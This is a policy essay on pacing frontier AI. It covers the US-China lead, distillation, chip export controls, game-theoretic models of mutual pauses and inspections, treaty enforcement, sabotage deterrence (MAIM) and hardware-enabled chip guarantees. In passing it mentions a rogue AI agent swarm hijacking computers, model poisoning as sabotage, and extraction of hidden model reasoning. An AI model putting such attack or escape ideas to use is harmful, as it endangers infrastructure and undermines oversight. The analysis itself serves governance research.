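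The gap between open and closed models is different from the gap between the two countries. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed model keeps control of it. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. A government can use that figure to estimate how soon a dangerous ability might become available to everyone. It is less useful for estimating how long American companies could slow down, because some open models are American and some Chinese models are closed. But if the best open models of 2026 were Chinese, the gap between the countries can't have been much more than four months on this index that year, well below the longer-run average of seven.

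All these estimates date a model by its public release. American companies often wait months to release their best models, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* therefore adds two months to the American lead, which would make it about nine months.

### Spending the lead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) treats the lead as time democracies can use to work on safety. He wrote the essay in September, after a summer in which he thought AI had begun to advance much faster by helping to build its own successors. The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him. He feared that within six to twelve months, a similar but more capable swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels would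 greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei's plan has three steps: independent evaluators inside each company, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. The democracies' lead over China restricts how much the second step can slow development. If they slow down by more than that lead, he writes, "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead."

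Suppose the lead is seven months and China gains nothing from American progress. If American companies work at half speed, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after 14 months. At three-quarters speed it lasts 28 months, and after a complete stop it lasts seven. In each case the Americans end up seven months behind where they would otherwise have been. A gentler slowdown spreads the same delay over a longer period, and seven months is well short of the year or two that Amodei wants.

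But China does gain from American progress. ChinaTalk compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who saves energy by riding behind another. The companies train their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation), copy methods that others have shown to work, and can wait for training data to become cheaper. IFP estimated that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead. The measured gap is smaller, and IFP attributes about 6.5 months of the difference to distillation. The evidence for this is thin, but ChinaTalk suspects that the total benefit of following is larger.

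If following American companies saves Chinese companies about six months, an American slowdown would slow China too. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, and the balance might hardly change. Limits on research compute would use up part of the American lead, but probably not all of it. Delaying releases would use up less of the lead but would also do less for safety, because it wouldn't limit what companies do with their models internally.

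*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the American lead in compute matters more than a research lead of a few months. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times China's total compute and thinks China would need years to close the gap. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which he thinks might make its research 1.9 times as fast. It could therefore match the Chinese laboratory's speed with part of its chips and use the rest for safety and security. But he considers the lead illusory if China can steal models or research secrets, and his argument would weaken if export controls failed or if China pooled its chips and the United States couldn't.

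### Can the United States buy more time?

Amodei wants to keep the lead as large as possible. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his methods as restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protecting models against theft, and countering unauthorised distillation.

Anthropic had argued for chip controls before it argued for pacing. Testifying for the company in the Senate, Chhabra (2025) said that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant factor under American control that could let China close the gap. Anthropic repeated the argument in a May 2026 paper, citing an analysis, summarised by The Decoder, in which Huawei's total computing capacity is 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Money is also a constraint. In testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan contrasted Alibaba's three-year, $53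 billion plan with the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone.

Chip controls do less if a Chinese company can skip the most expensive part of training by copying another company's model, a practice called distillation. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, argues that distillation makes chip controls insufficient to preserve a strategic lead. Anthropic and OpenAI have responded by hiding their models' full reasoning and looking for signs of extraction. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers collect 90% to 99% less data, and OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to less than 1%. These are the companies' own figures, and both have a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying their products.

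A Chinese company can hide its identity by using resellers that offer access to Claude through foreign proxies. The safeguards also protect some abilities better than others. Hiding a model's reasoning matters less when it writes software, because the customer still sees the code and most of the steps the model takes, and can test whether the code works. ChinaTalk reports that an Alibaba campaign of 151 million exchanges with Claude concentrated on software engineering and long tasks. A model would need those skills to help build its successor, so the safeguards may be least effective for the most dangerous abilities.

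Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI, published a reply to Amodei in December 2026. When she visited Washington, several people told her that stricter export controls and curbs on distillation would make the United States comfortable with pacing. She asked how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. The policies suggested that the United States would always want a larger one.

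Qian thinks the demand for a bigger lead comes more from anxiety than from measurements. People who worry that China is catching up often point to its engineers, electricity or data. She replies that 87 of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 still did in 2025. Industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity, and more power can't replace missing chips. Raw data also matters less than it did, because companies now do much more of their training after the first stage, with specialised data that China's young industry struggles to supply. She warns that if each new Chinese strength can justify getting further ahead first, opponents of regulating the speed of AI will always be able to use this argument.

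Her objection is good, because a government that won't say what lead would be enough can postpone restraint forever. But it doesn't show that the present lead is enough, which depends on what the extra time would be used for and what a rival could do with a temporary advantage. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) similarly asks which capabilities the United States needs to lead in, for how long, and how China would react if the United States obtained an overwhelming advantage.

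China might become less willing to sign an agreement. Officials who see export controls as an attempt to hold their country down will find it harder to believe that the government imposing them wants to share the benefits of restraint. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's proposal as such an attempt. IFP staff disagree about the overall effect. Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that extending the lead would allow more time to manage the risks and give the United States more leverage in negotiations. That leverage would be of little use unless Washington were prepared to trade away some of its advantage, for example by loosening controls once China had accepted inspections.

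### What happens when the leader stops

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a working paper from November 2026, Texas A&M University economist Li Gan tries to calculate how much time a lead provides. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive the algebra and write the simulations, then checked the output. Gan first considers a leader that holds back alone.

The model starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader covers this distance in 18 months. Compute doubles every six months, but doubling the pace of research takes four times the research compute, so compute growth alone doubles the pace only once a year. Better AI also speeds up research, making it ten times as fast at the end as at the beginning with the same compute. The second half of the distance takes only about three months.

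The follower does its own research and also learns from the leader. Gan calls this second source of progress diffusion. If *a* is the speed of the follower's own research, *G* is the gap and *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, then:

follower's speed = *a* + *δG*

time to catch a halted leader = ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ*

Diffusion slows as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy. In a simplified case, a follower six months behind has been keeping pace with the leader, making 0.2 months of progress each month through its own research and 0.8 through diffusion. If the leader stops, the gap falls to about 3.5 months after three months, 1.9 after six and 0.8 after nine, and closes after about twelve. A follower that had kept pace entirely through its own research would close the same gap in six.

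In Gan's full version, a follower six months behind draws 81% of its initial progress from the leader and needs 12 months to catch up. Nobody has measured the 81%. Gan based the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time on judgements by the AI Futures Project, then calculated the share that would make them consistent. In the simplified calculation, that share would be 94% if the true lead were four months and 58% if it were eight. The model therefore explains why a lead might last longer than it looks, but it is not independent evidence that the lead would last a year.

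A leader that slows down without stopping may never be overtaken. If it continues at half speed in the simplified case, its six-month lead shrinks and levels off near 2.25 months, because the follower's own research is slower than the leader's reduced pace. But the leader loses much of its safety margin. If it then stopped completely, the follower would catch up in about seven months, compared with twelve if the leader had stopped with its full six-month lead.

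In the full model, the leader can stay ahead by devoting as little as 0.86% of its compute to capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. This result comes from assuming a very weak follower, whose research is only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow. China's real share is probably higher. Parrack's ratio implies 11% and IFP's about 6%, although Chinese companies use much of their compute to serve customers.

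Gan also estimates that the risk of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, but 29% if the leader pauses for 12 months and continues its safety research. These estimates start from another AI Futures Project scenario figure, a 75% chance of catastrophe for a country developing at full speed. Gan also assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from both, perhaps by defending everyone against the other's AI. If the slower country remains dangerous until it finishes too, the pause only reduces the risk from 99% to 94%.

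Some rules that reduce the leader's own risk increase the risk to the world. One rule in the model requires researchers to use an older AI system, which resembles Amodei's proposal to wait before using a new system to build the next. This lowers the leader's own risk from 75% to 68%, but raises the global risk from 80% to 87% when a follower is racing behind. A monthly ceiling on risk raises the global risk to 97%. Both rules slow the leader most near the end, when AI is very capable, and the unrestrained follower can then catch up. Holding research to a constant 5% of compute, with 25% for safety, spreads the delay more evenly and lowers the global risk to 41%.

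The leader could also try to widen its lead. In the model, halving the rate of diffusion, a rough stand-in for better security and curbs on copying, raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, closer to what chip controls do, raises it to 13.3. These gains are useful but modest, and Gan leaves out what they would cost. With diffusion halved, the leader could pause for about 15 months before losing its lead. That is long enough for the lower end of Amodei's year or two, but only if the AI Futures Project's 12-month estimate is right.

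### Why a mutual pause has a clock

If both countries pause capability research, neither gains on the other, and both can keep working on safety. Gan estimates that a 12-month mutual pause would lower the risk of catastrophe to 27% and a 36-month pause would lower it to 2.3%, assuming that both comply and that the danger ends once the first country finishes. But both keep adding chips and data centres during the pause. So a follower that starts cheating in the second year has the same gap to close as one that cheats from the first day, but much more compute to close it with.

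The leader therefore has less and less time to respond, although its visible lead hasn't changed. Gan calls this time the response window and assumes that it lasts until the follower draws level. To find out when the agreement stops being worthwhile, Gan gives each country these payoffs:

- 3.2 if it cheats and the other never responds;
- 2.5 if both pause;
- 1.0 if both race;
- 0.6 if it keeps waiting while the other races.

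The payoffs combine the value of surviving, the value of strategic control, the cost of development and the chance of catastrophe. In Gan's example, survival is worth 1 and control is worth 4, split equally between the two countries. With a 10% chance of catastrophe and a cost of 0.2 for the pause, cooperation is worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and monitoring can change it. A cheat that goes undiscovered gains 0.7. If the other country finds out in time, it restarts its programme, and the cheat ends up in a race and loses 1.5. A 32% chance of discovery within the response window is therefore enough to deter cheating. When the window shrinks, inspectors must work faster to keep the chance at 32%, and the cost rises:

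| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Discoveries per month needed for deterrence | Value of agreement after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Each country gets a payoff of 1.0 from racing, so it won't join an agreement worth less than that. With Gan's figure for the cost of monitoring, the agreement's value falls to 1.0 when the window shrinks to 6.89 months, at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for them.

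This kind of deterrence may not reassure a nervous government. If the chance of discovery is 32%, a country that cheats has a 68% chance of succeeding. In the example, a government that insisted on a 90% chance of catching its rival in time would need, even on the first day, more than three times as much monitoring as either country is willing to pay for. Racing also remains a stable outcome, as in a stag hunt, so the model shows when an agreement could hold but not that the countries would reach one.

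### What moves the date

Gan changes the assumptions one at a time, with these results:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
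| The follower's own research is about a quarter as fast as the leader's | 8.0 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind | never |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The leader expects 55% of control after a race | 10.8 |

The cost of monitoring is the most important thing engineers could improve. At half the cost, the agreement in the example holds for almost all of the 36-month pause. After month 31.8, a country that cheated wouldn't have time to catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

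Shared safety research helps by making the agreement more valuable. If the follower matches the leader's safety work, simulated risk during a 36-month pause falls by about a third. When Gan applies that reduction to the game, the value of cooperation rises from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating is then less tempting, both countries will pay more for inspections, and a window of 5.44 months is enough. The benefit remains if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by less than 27%.

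An agreement is harder to keep when the two countries have nearly equal compute. A follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Halving the cost would let an agreement start, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months. The real situation probably lies between this case and the main example. On Gan's assumptions, a country with a sixteenth of the leader's compute would do research a quarter as fast, and the limit for such a follower in the table is about month eight.

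The last row of the table is relevant to the dispute over export controls. These controls lengthen the response window by slowing the follower, but they may also make the leader more likely to win a race. If so, the follower has less to gain from joint restraint and more reason to cheat. Even an expected share of 55% for the leader brings the limit forward by eight months. Gan's model doesn't link the two effects, so it can't show whether a wider lead would make an agreement last longer.

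Gan describes the inputs as illustrative, and 18.9 months is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The result depends heavily on several assumptions:

- No evidence supports the values Gan gives to survival and control, and the price of monitoring is also a chosen number.
- A country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes the frozen frontier. If only finishing first matters, the follower gains nothing by cheating in the main example. Even if the leader waits out the full 36 months, it still finishes first.
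- Discoveries are always true and public, and the leader can restart at once.
- The follower's response window is fixed at 12 months. If it also shrinks as compute grows, the limit may come at month 12.4.
- Compute keeps doubling every six months, whatever the countries agree.

The threat to restart must also be believable. In the main example, a country prefers racing to waiting once it discovers its rival has cheated. If governments believed the 80% risk of catastrophe from the simulations, the leader would rather let a cheating rival go ahead than join the race, so inspections would deter nobody at first. By month 6.1, safety research would make a race safe enough for the threat to work, and cooperation could then be sustained until month 10.4. If unrestrained development carried a 25% risk instead of 75%, the threat would work immediately, but cooperation would be worth so little that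 it would collapse within days.

Plan A calls for a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040, more than three times as long as the main example allows. If the example's pause lasted that long, then by Gan's equations the follower would need little more than a month to catch up by the end. For the pause to hold, monitoring would have to cost about a sixth of what Gan assumes. Plan A has features that the example lacks, including published research and the power to destroy a rival's new chips. But it also aims for a tie between the two countries, and a tie shortens the time a pause can last.

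Negotiators could require faster detection as the pause went on or schedule an earlier restart. They could also limit the growth of compute. In Gan's model, the window shrinks only because research capacity grows, so Tom Davidson's proposal to ban new data centres would keep it from shrinking. In practice, better algorithms would still shorten the window.

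## What could deter a rival from refusing or cheating?

To deter cheating, a country that discovers a rival's secret AI project in time to respond must act, and the rival must have expected this when it decided whether to cheat. Deterrence must also work on a power that signs no agreement and openly pursues AGI. Unlike a member that cheats, such a power has broken no promise and never agreed to inspections or penalties, and if it is the United States or China, nobody can easily force it to stop.

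### A draft treaty with penalties

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 includes responses to both refusal and cheating. The United States and China would lead a coalition as the first two members of an Executive Council, which could admit other powerful states later. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval for runs above 10²² FLOP, and allow no more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored sites. A technical body would track chips and coordinate inspections to enforce these limits.

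The draft also restricts research, because better methods weaken any limit on compute. One invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress. The restrictions cover research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, training across many unmonitored sites, and better AI chips. Members could not fund, publish or teach prohibited work. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

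Governments would have to keep track of people to enforce restraint on AI research. Officials would interview researchers, monitor where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 research staff, few enough that governments might be able to track a large share of them. They suggest incentives as well as penalties, and cite a centre founded in 1994 that kept former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful jobs.

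### A power that never joins

Scher and colleagues expect that the United States and China together could bring in nearly every other country by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and possibly by imposing sanctions on countries that stayed out. The coalition would use export controls to keep non-members from having large numbers of AI chips or the machines that make them. This is a serious threat to a middle-sized country, because only a few suppliers make the most advanced chips and both superpowers would enforce the restriction.

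The same tools would be much less effective against a superpower. If China refused, Washington could hardly threaten to cut off advanced chips, since it already restricts them. Offering to relax the controls might have more effect. If the United States refused, the coalition would be trying to deny chips to the country whose companies design most of them. Sanctions on either would also hurt the countries that imposed them. The draft provides for an appeal to the UN Security Council, but both countries have a veto there. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the two countries are essential to any deal and say it must accommodate their strategic interests.

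Other countries may therefore have to make joining worth a superpower's while. In *Part III* of a study of AI chips that could verify or enforce rules, Aarne and Petrie (2025) use a simple model to show how much this might take. Keeping the present balance of power is worth 1 to each country, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. Suppose winning is worth 1.5 and a race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. A leader with an 80% chance of winning then gets 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from racing, which is more than 1, so it stays out of the agreement.

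The follower could change the leader's mind with concessions that made cooperation worth more than 1.08. The leader would also join if it believed the risk of catastrophe was 20%, because racing would then be worth only 0.96. With these numbers, good evidence of danger would be as effective as modest concessions. But a leader that valued winning at twice the present balance would still prefer to race at a 20% risk, and nobody knows what value Washington would put on winning.

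### Threatening sabotage

Some strategists propose deterring a superpower even if it refuses to sign an agreement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in *Superintelligence Strategy*. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower dared to strike first because the other could still destroy it in return. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. Alexandr Wang is now at Meta, where he leads an AI project of the kind a rival might want to sabotage.

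*Superintelligence Strategy*, an AI Safety Newsletter summary from Hendrycks's own organisation, argues that a state that builds superintelligence could undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control of the system, or endanger everyone if it loses control. Rivals therefore have good reason to stop the project before it succeeds. A government that foresees this may decide not to start, without any rival having to attack.

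Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, who also worked on the draft treaty, describe the possible attacks in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). A state could begin with cyberattacks or by poisoning a model so that it malfunctions. In more extreme cases it could destroy data centres or the supply chain for AI chips. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds strikes on the energy infrastructure that training depends on.

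According to Barnett and Scher, MAIM is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's AI work and has enough ability to sabotage it. A government would have to know that a dangerous project existed, how far it had got and where its computers were. After an attack, it would also have to know whether the project had stopped. A country that is behind in AI can threaten sabotage as well as the leader can, because it doesn't need to match a rival's models to damage the data centres that run them. MAIM is therefore one of the few ideas that could restrain the United States if it refused to join an agreement.

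The first weak point is detection, which is the subject of AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. Satellite photographs of a data centre can't show whether the machines inside are answering customers' questions or building a better AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that algorithms and chips also improve without any large cluster in a known place. They argue that sabotage can slow AI but probably can't stop it permanently, because developers will eventually be able to surpass today's most advanced AI without big data centres.

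The threat also needs a red line, and AI development has no obvious one. A missile launch is a single event, but AI systems improve in many small steps, and there is no accepted test for which step would justify an attack. A cautious government can't tell where to stop, and a bold one can keep taking steps that each seem too small to fight over. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the threat works only on leaders who already think their rivals see advanced AI as decisive or extremely dangerous. A president who regards AI as almost entirely good may not expect a rival to bomb a data centre over it.

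Their greatest worry is escalation. Even in wars between countries with strong hackers, cyberattacks have rarely done severe damage to a chosen target, and frontier projects may use AI to fix their own security flaws. If sabotage stopped working, missiles would be the only threat left. A government might then fire at a data centre because it wrongly believed a rival was training a dangerous system there, and the rival might have nuclear weapons. But the record on cyberattacks predates models such as Mythos, and better AI may help attackers as much as defenders.

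Hendrycks and his co-authors treat missile strikes as a last resort after covert sabotage and open cyberattacks. They think threatening a rival's project would cost less, and fail less often, than trying to stay ahead of it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics by arguing that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. They think governments will probably threaten sabotage whatever anyone recommends, and that the right stabilising measures could make the threats less dangerous.

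That is a good answer to people who think rejecting MAIM would end the threats. It is weaker on detection and red lines, because the measures that would help most, such as agreed limits and data centre visits, require the cooperation that a refusing power has withheld. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether MAIM or an open race carries the greater risk of nuclear war. They think deterrence deserves more study, mainly to gain time if a catastrophe or a decisive advantage seemed imminent.

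### A member that cheats

Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a member that suspects another of cheating first asks it for an explanation. The accused government must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for an answer. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the Executive Council can call a challenge inspection, and the host must admit inspectors within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials from other members may watch the site and search anyone who leaves.

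If the council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Members would normally try trade and asset restrictions, visa bans and the Security Council first. A member could take Protective Actions on its own if it had credible evidence, and the council would review the decision.

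The attacks are much like those in MAIM, but an attacker would have to publish its purpose, its targets and its conditions for stopping. It could not annex territory or try to change a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the same rules would apply to attacks on non-members.

The United States or China could block a challenge inspection of its own site, because each inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council and the two countries are its first members. Refusing would look bad, but the other country would still have to tolerate the suspicion or act alone. In addition, no member has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year, which is too few to settle many doubts about a country with hundreds of possible sites.

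Sanctions usually take months to hurt, and a government that expects a decisive advantage may accept a recession to get it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think penalties would have to be very strong and perhaps apply even to small violations, and they find few concrete proposals that would meet this standard.

The promise not to retaliate is hard to believe. Scher and colleagues cite precedents including Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. These show that states will attack a programme they fear. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the precedents are weak evidence of whether a state would bomb a data centre in the United States or China, which do have them.

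Scher and colleagues find it hard to predict how well enforcement would work. They expect leaders to weigh the risk of a hidden project against the risk of scrapping the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Their draft agreement also leaves existing chips in use, so a member that broke the rules openly might advance quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories could delay such a member by a decade or more, but it would also end much of the safe use of AI. New training methods that need less computation could weaken the agreement. Scher and colleagues already see early signs of this in models that become more capable by computing for longer when they answer.

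In 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt, and the version of their paper published in July 2026 still says that the political will doesn't exist. They therefore sketch a path that starts small. The two governments would begin by promising not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on each other's power grids, hospitals and other critical systems. Later they would open secure channels between senior officials and give notice of large training runs. The incident channel that the two governments agreed to in September 2026 resembles one of these early steps, none of which carries a penalty.

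### Chips that report and chips that refuse

Governments could make cheating harder by building the rules into the hardware. Aarne and Petrie study a design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, in which a guard processor sealed in with each AI chip monitors what the chip does. The processor could support two different kinds of agreement.

In one design, the chips only give other countries proof that their owner is following the rules, and governments impose any punishment. In the other, the chips enforce the rules themselves, for instance by blocking the training of a model above a certain size unless it has passed safety checks. The owner couldn't remove the rules, because the chips would accept changes only with cryptographic signatures from all or most of the members. A country that wanted to leave would have to manufacture new chips without the locks, which would give the others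 time to react.

Aarne and Petrie think that an agreement in which chips only report violations would probably be more stable than one in which chips enforce the rules. Suppose country A secretly finds a way to defeat the system, and country B later discovers this. Under a reporting agreement, B can put all of its own chips to unrestricted use the same day. Under an enforcement agreement, B's chips remain restricted, and A can withhold the signature that B needs to change the rules. A then builds up a lead while B works to defeat the restrictions on its own chips. The first country to leave a reporting agreement therefore gains less, although leaving is easier.

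The model from the section on refusal shows how much this matters. Breaking an agreement pays if the value of winning, multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe and by the cheat's chance of winning, comes to more than 1. The formula gives the chance of winning that a cheat would need:

| Value of winning (present balance = 1) | If a race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe | If it carries a 33% risk |
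|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 74% | over 99% |
| 2 | 56% | 75% |
| 3 | 37% | 50% |

If both countries are equally strong and B responds at once, A's chance of winning stays near 50%, which is low enough to deter A in the first two rows. In the first row, the 74% figure means B could be quite slow to detect cheating and still deter A. No kind of chip can deter A when winning is worth 3 and the risk is 10%, because A gains by cheating even if B catches it immediately.

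Aarne and Petrie consider 1.5 a reasonable figure, but they say that a state which valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount would value winning at between 2 and 10. They also assume that defeat by a rival is as bad as a catastrophe. They admit that most governments would rather lose to other people than be destroyed by an AI, which makes racing more tempting than the table suggests.

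Reporting is also risky because every member would still have huge numbers of unrestricted chips, so if the agreement collapsed, all of them could rush into the dangerous work at once. Enforcement would be better if a few hours of cheating could be decisive, though Aarne and Petrie don't find that plausible at present. They see promise in combining the two, with chips that block a few especially dangerous kinds of training and report on the rest. Chips could also need a renewable licence to keep working, as under Plan A. A government that claimed to have lost a shipment could then agree to have those chips switched off, so nobody would have to suspect they were running in a hidden data centre.

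### Leaving lawfully

A country that changes its mind doesn't have to cheat if it can withdraw. An easy exit makes governments more willing to sign, but it also makes their promise worth less to the others. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, compares the exit terms of eight earlier agreements, treating the two on the ozone layer as one:

| Agreement | Notice | Other terms |
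|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years | Minimum term of about 14 years; no reason needed; one notice ends the treaty for all |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 3 months | "Extraordinary events" |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | 3 months | "Extraordinary events" |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | 6 months | "Extraordinary events" |
| Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on ozone (1985, 1987) | 1 year | Only after four years |
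| START nuclear arms treaty (1991) | 6 months | "Extraordinary events"; 15-year term |
| Paris Agreement on climate (2015) | 1 year | Only after three years |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | 1 year | "Extraordinary events"; no exit during an armed conflict |

Finke gives the Non-Proliferation Treaty's notice period for withdrawal as six months, but the treaty sets it at three. None of the eight treaties sets conditions for ending the whole agreement once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit terms deal mainly with a state that wants to leave early. Five let a member withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The member makes that judgement itself, so the clause mostly requires it to give a reason and wait.

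Omitting an exit clause from a treaty wouldn't necessarily stop members from withdrawing. International law allows a state to withdraw after a fundamental and unforeseen change in the circumstances on which its consent depended. Finke thinks this could apply if a country outside the treaty gained a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members.

He proposes four months' notice because of the same danger. Suppose an outsider that used to be far behind buys enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre for them. The members need to be free of the limit by the time it opens. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale AI data centre takes 12 months, but the quickest completed build of any frontier data centre took about four. A member that gave notice when the outsider broke ground could therefore still stay ahead. Four months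 is a fairly short notice period, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that the researchers Koremenos and Nau analysed.

The figure would have to fall if builders became faster, and could rise if members had advance warning of an outsider's chips. It also suits an outside threat better than a superpower that wants to race, since the other superpower would have only four months to prepare. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI.

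Finke's proposal also gives the agreement a five-year term, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely relaxing the limits. If the members couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Finke acknowledges that a known end date lets companies that expect the limits to lapse spend the last years preparing to speed up development afterwards. By waiting, a rival may therefore be able to get much of what it would otherwise have to cheat for.

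Scher and colleagues make leaving far harder. Their draft has no end date and requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing country must give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. After it leaves, the remaining members could still attack it if they had credible evidence that it was working toward superintelligence. A government that leaves in order to race is very unlikely to give up its chips first, so for a superpower this clause serves mainly as a warning that leaving could mean war.

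## What happened to earlier restraints when a major power carried on?

Governments have restrained dangerous technologies, often while a major power refused to go along. The naval treaties of the 1920s collapsed soon after Japan left them. The bans on biological weapons and on nuclear tests in the atmosphere lasted even though some powers ignored them, but both restrained less than their supporters had wanted.

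### The Soviet Union signs and cheats

In July 1969 Britain proposed a treaty that would ban biological weapons and research on them, and allow on-site inspections. The United States ended its own offensive programme that November and soon destroyed its stocks. American and Soviet negotiators later removed the research ban and the inspections, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, a summary from CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in April 1972 and in force since March 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling the weapons. An agreement on AI research would need both provisions that the superpowers removed.

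At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. Five military facilities worked on the weapons, as did nearly 50 institutes and plants under civilian cover, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. One project developed bacteria that resisted several antibiotics at once.

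Some of the push for the Soviet biological weapons programme came from scientists. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, describes biologists who had fallen behind in genetics and "played the military card" to bring genetic engineering into Soviet science. Milton Leitenberg, who wrote a history of the programme with Zilinskas, gives another motive in slides for the University of Maryland (2013). He says the Soviet Union could gain a one-sided advantage because the Americans had stopped. If he is right, American restraint made cheating more attractive.

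The secrecy was effective. At Vector, a virus institute with 4,200 staff, only 30 people were cleared to know the work was offensive. This is discouraging for plans that rely on whistleblowers, although one senior scientist later said that only a child could have failed to see what the work was for.

Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention after anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 64 people. The Carter and Reagan administrations protested six or seven times, and Soviet diplomats replied that the accusations were harming the convention. Strong evidence came only when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major Soviet institute, defected in October 1989, more than 14 years after the convention took effect. The American and British governments then complained in private, partly because they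 didn't want to weaken Mikhail Gorbachev.

Gorbachev had limited control. The Politburo discussed destroying the stockpiles in 1986, but the defence ministry and the civilian programme kept getting extensions into 1990, and advanced research continued. Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme in April 1992 and later complained that his deputies were stonewalling him. A leader who sincerely agrees to pause AI research could similarly struggle to make an army or an intelligence agency comply.

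Foreign inspectors visited some Russian sites from 1991 to 1994. The visits ended after Russian negotiators insisted on equal access to American military laboratories overseas and on first agreeing long lists of definitions. Zilinskas reports that under Vladimir Putin, senior officials again claimed that the programme had been purely defensive. Nobody outside Russia can be sure that the whole programme has stopped.

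The norm against biological weapons still survived. The convention has 189 parties, and no government openly claims a right to such weapons. The norm lasted largely because the United States could deter an attack with nuclear weapons and saw no need to restart its biological programme when it suspected cheating. A government that suspected a secret AGI project, and thought AGI would be decisive, would find it much harder to do nothing.

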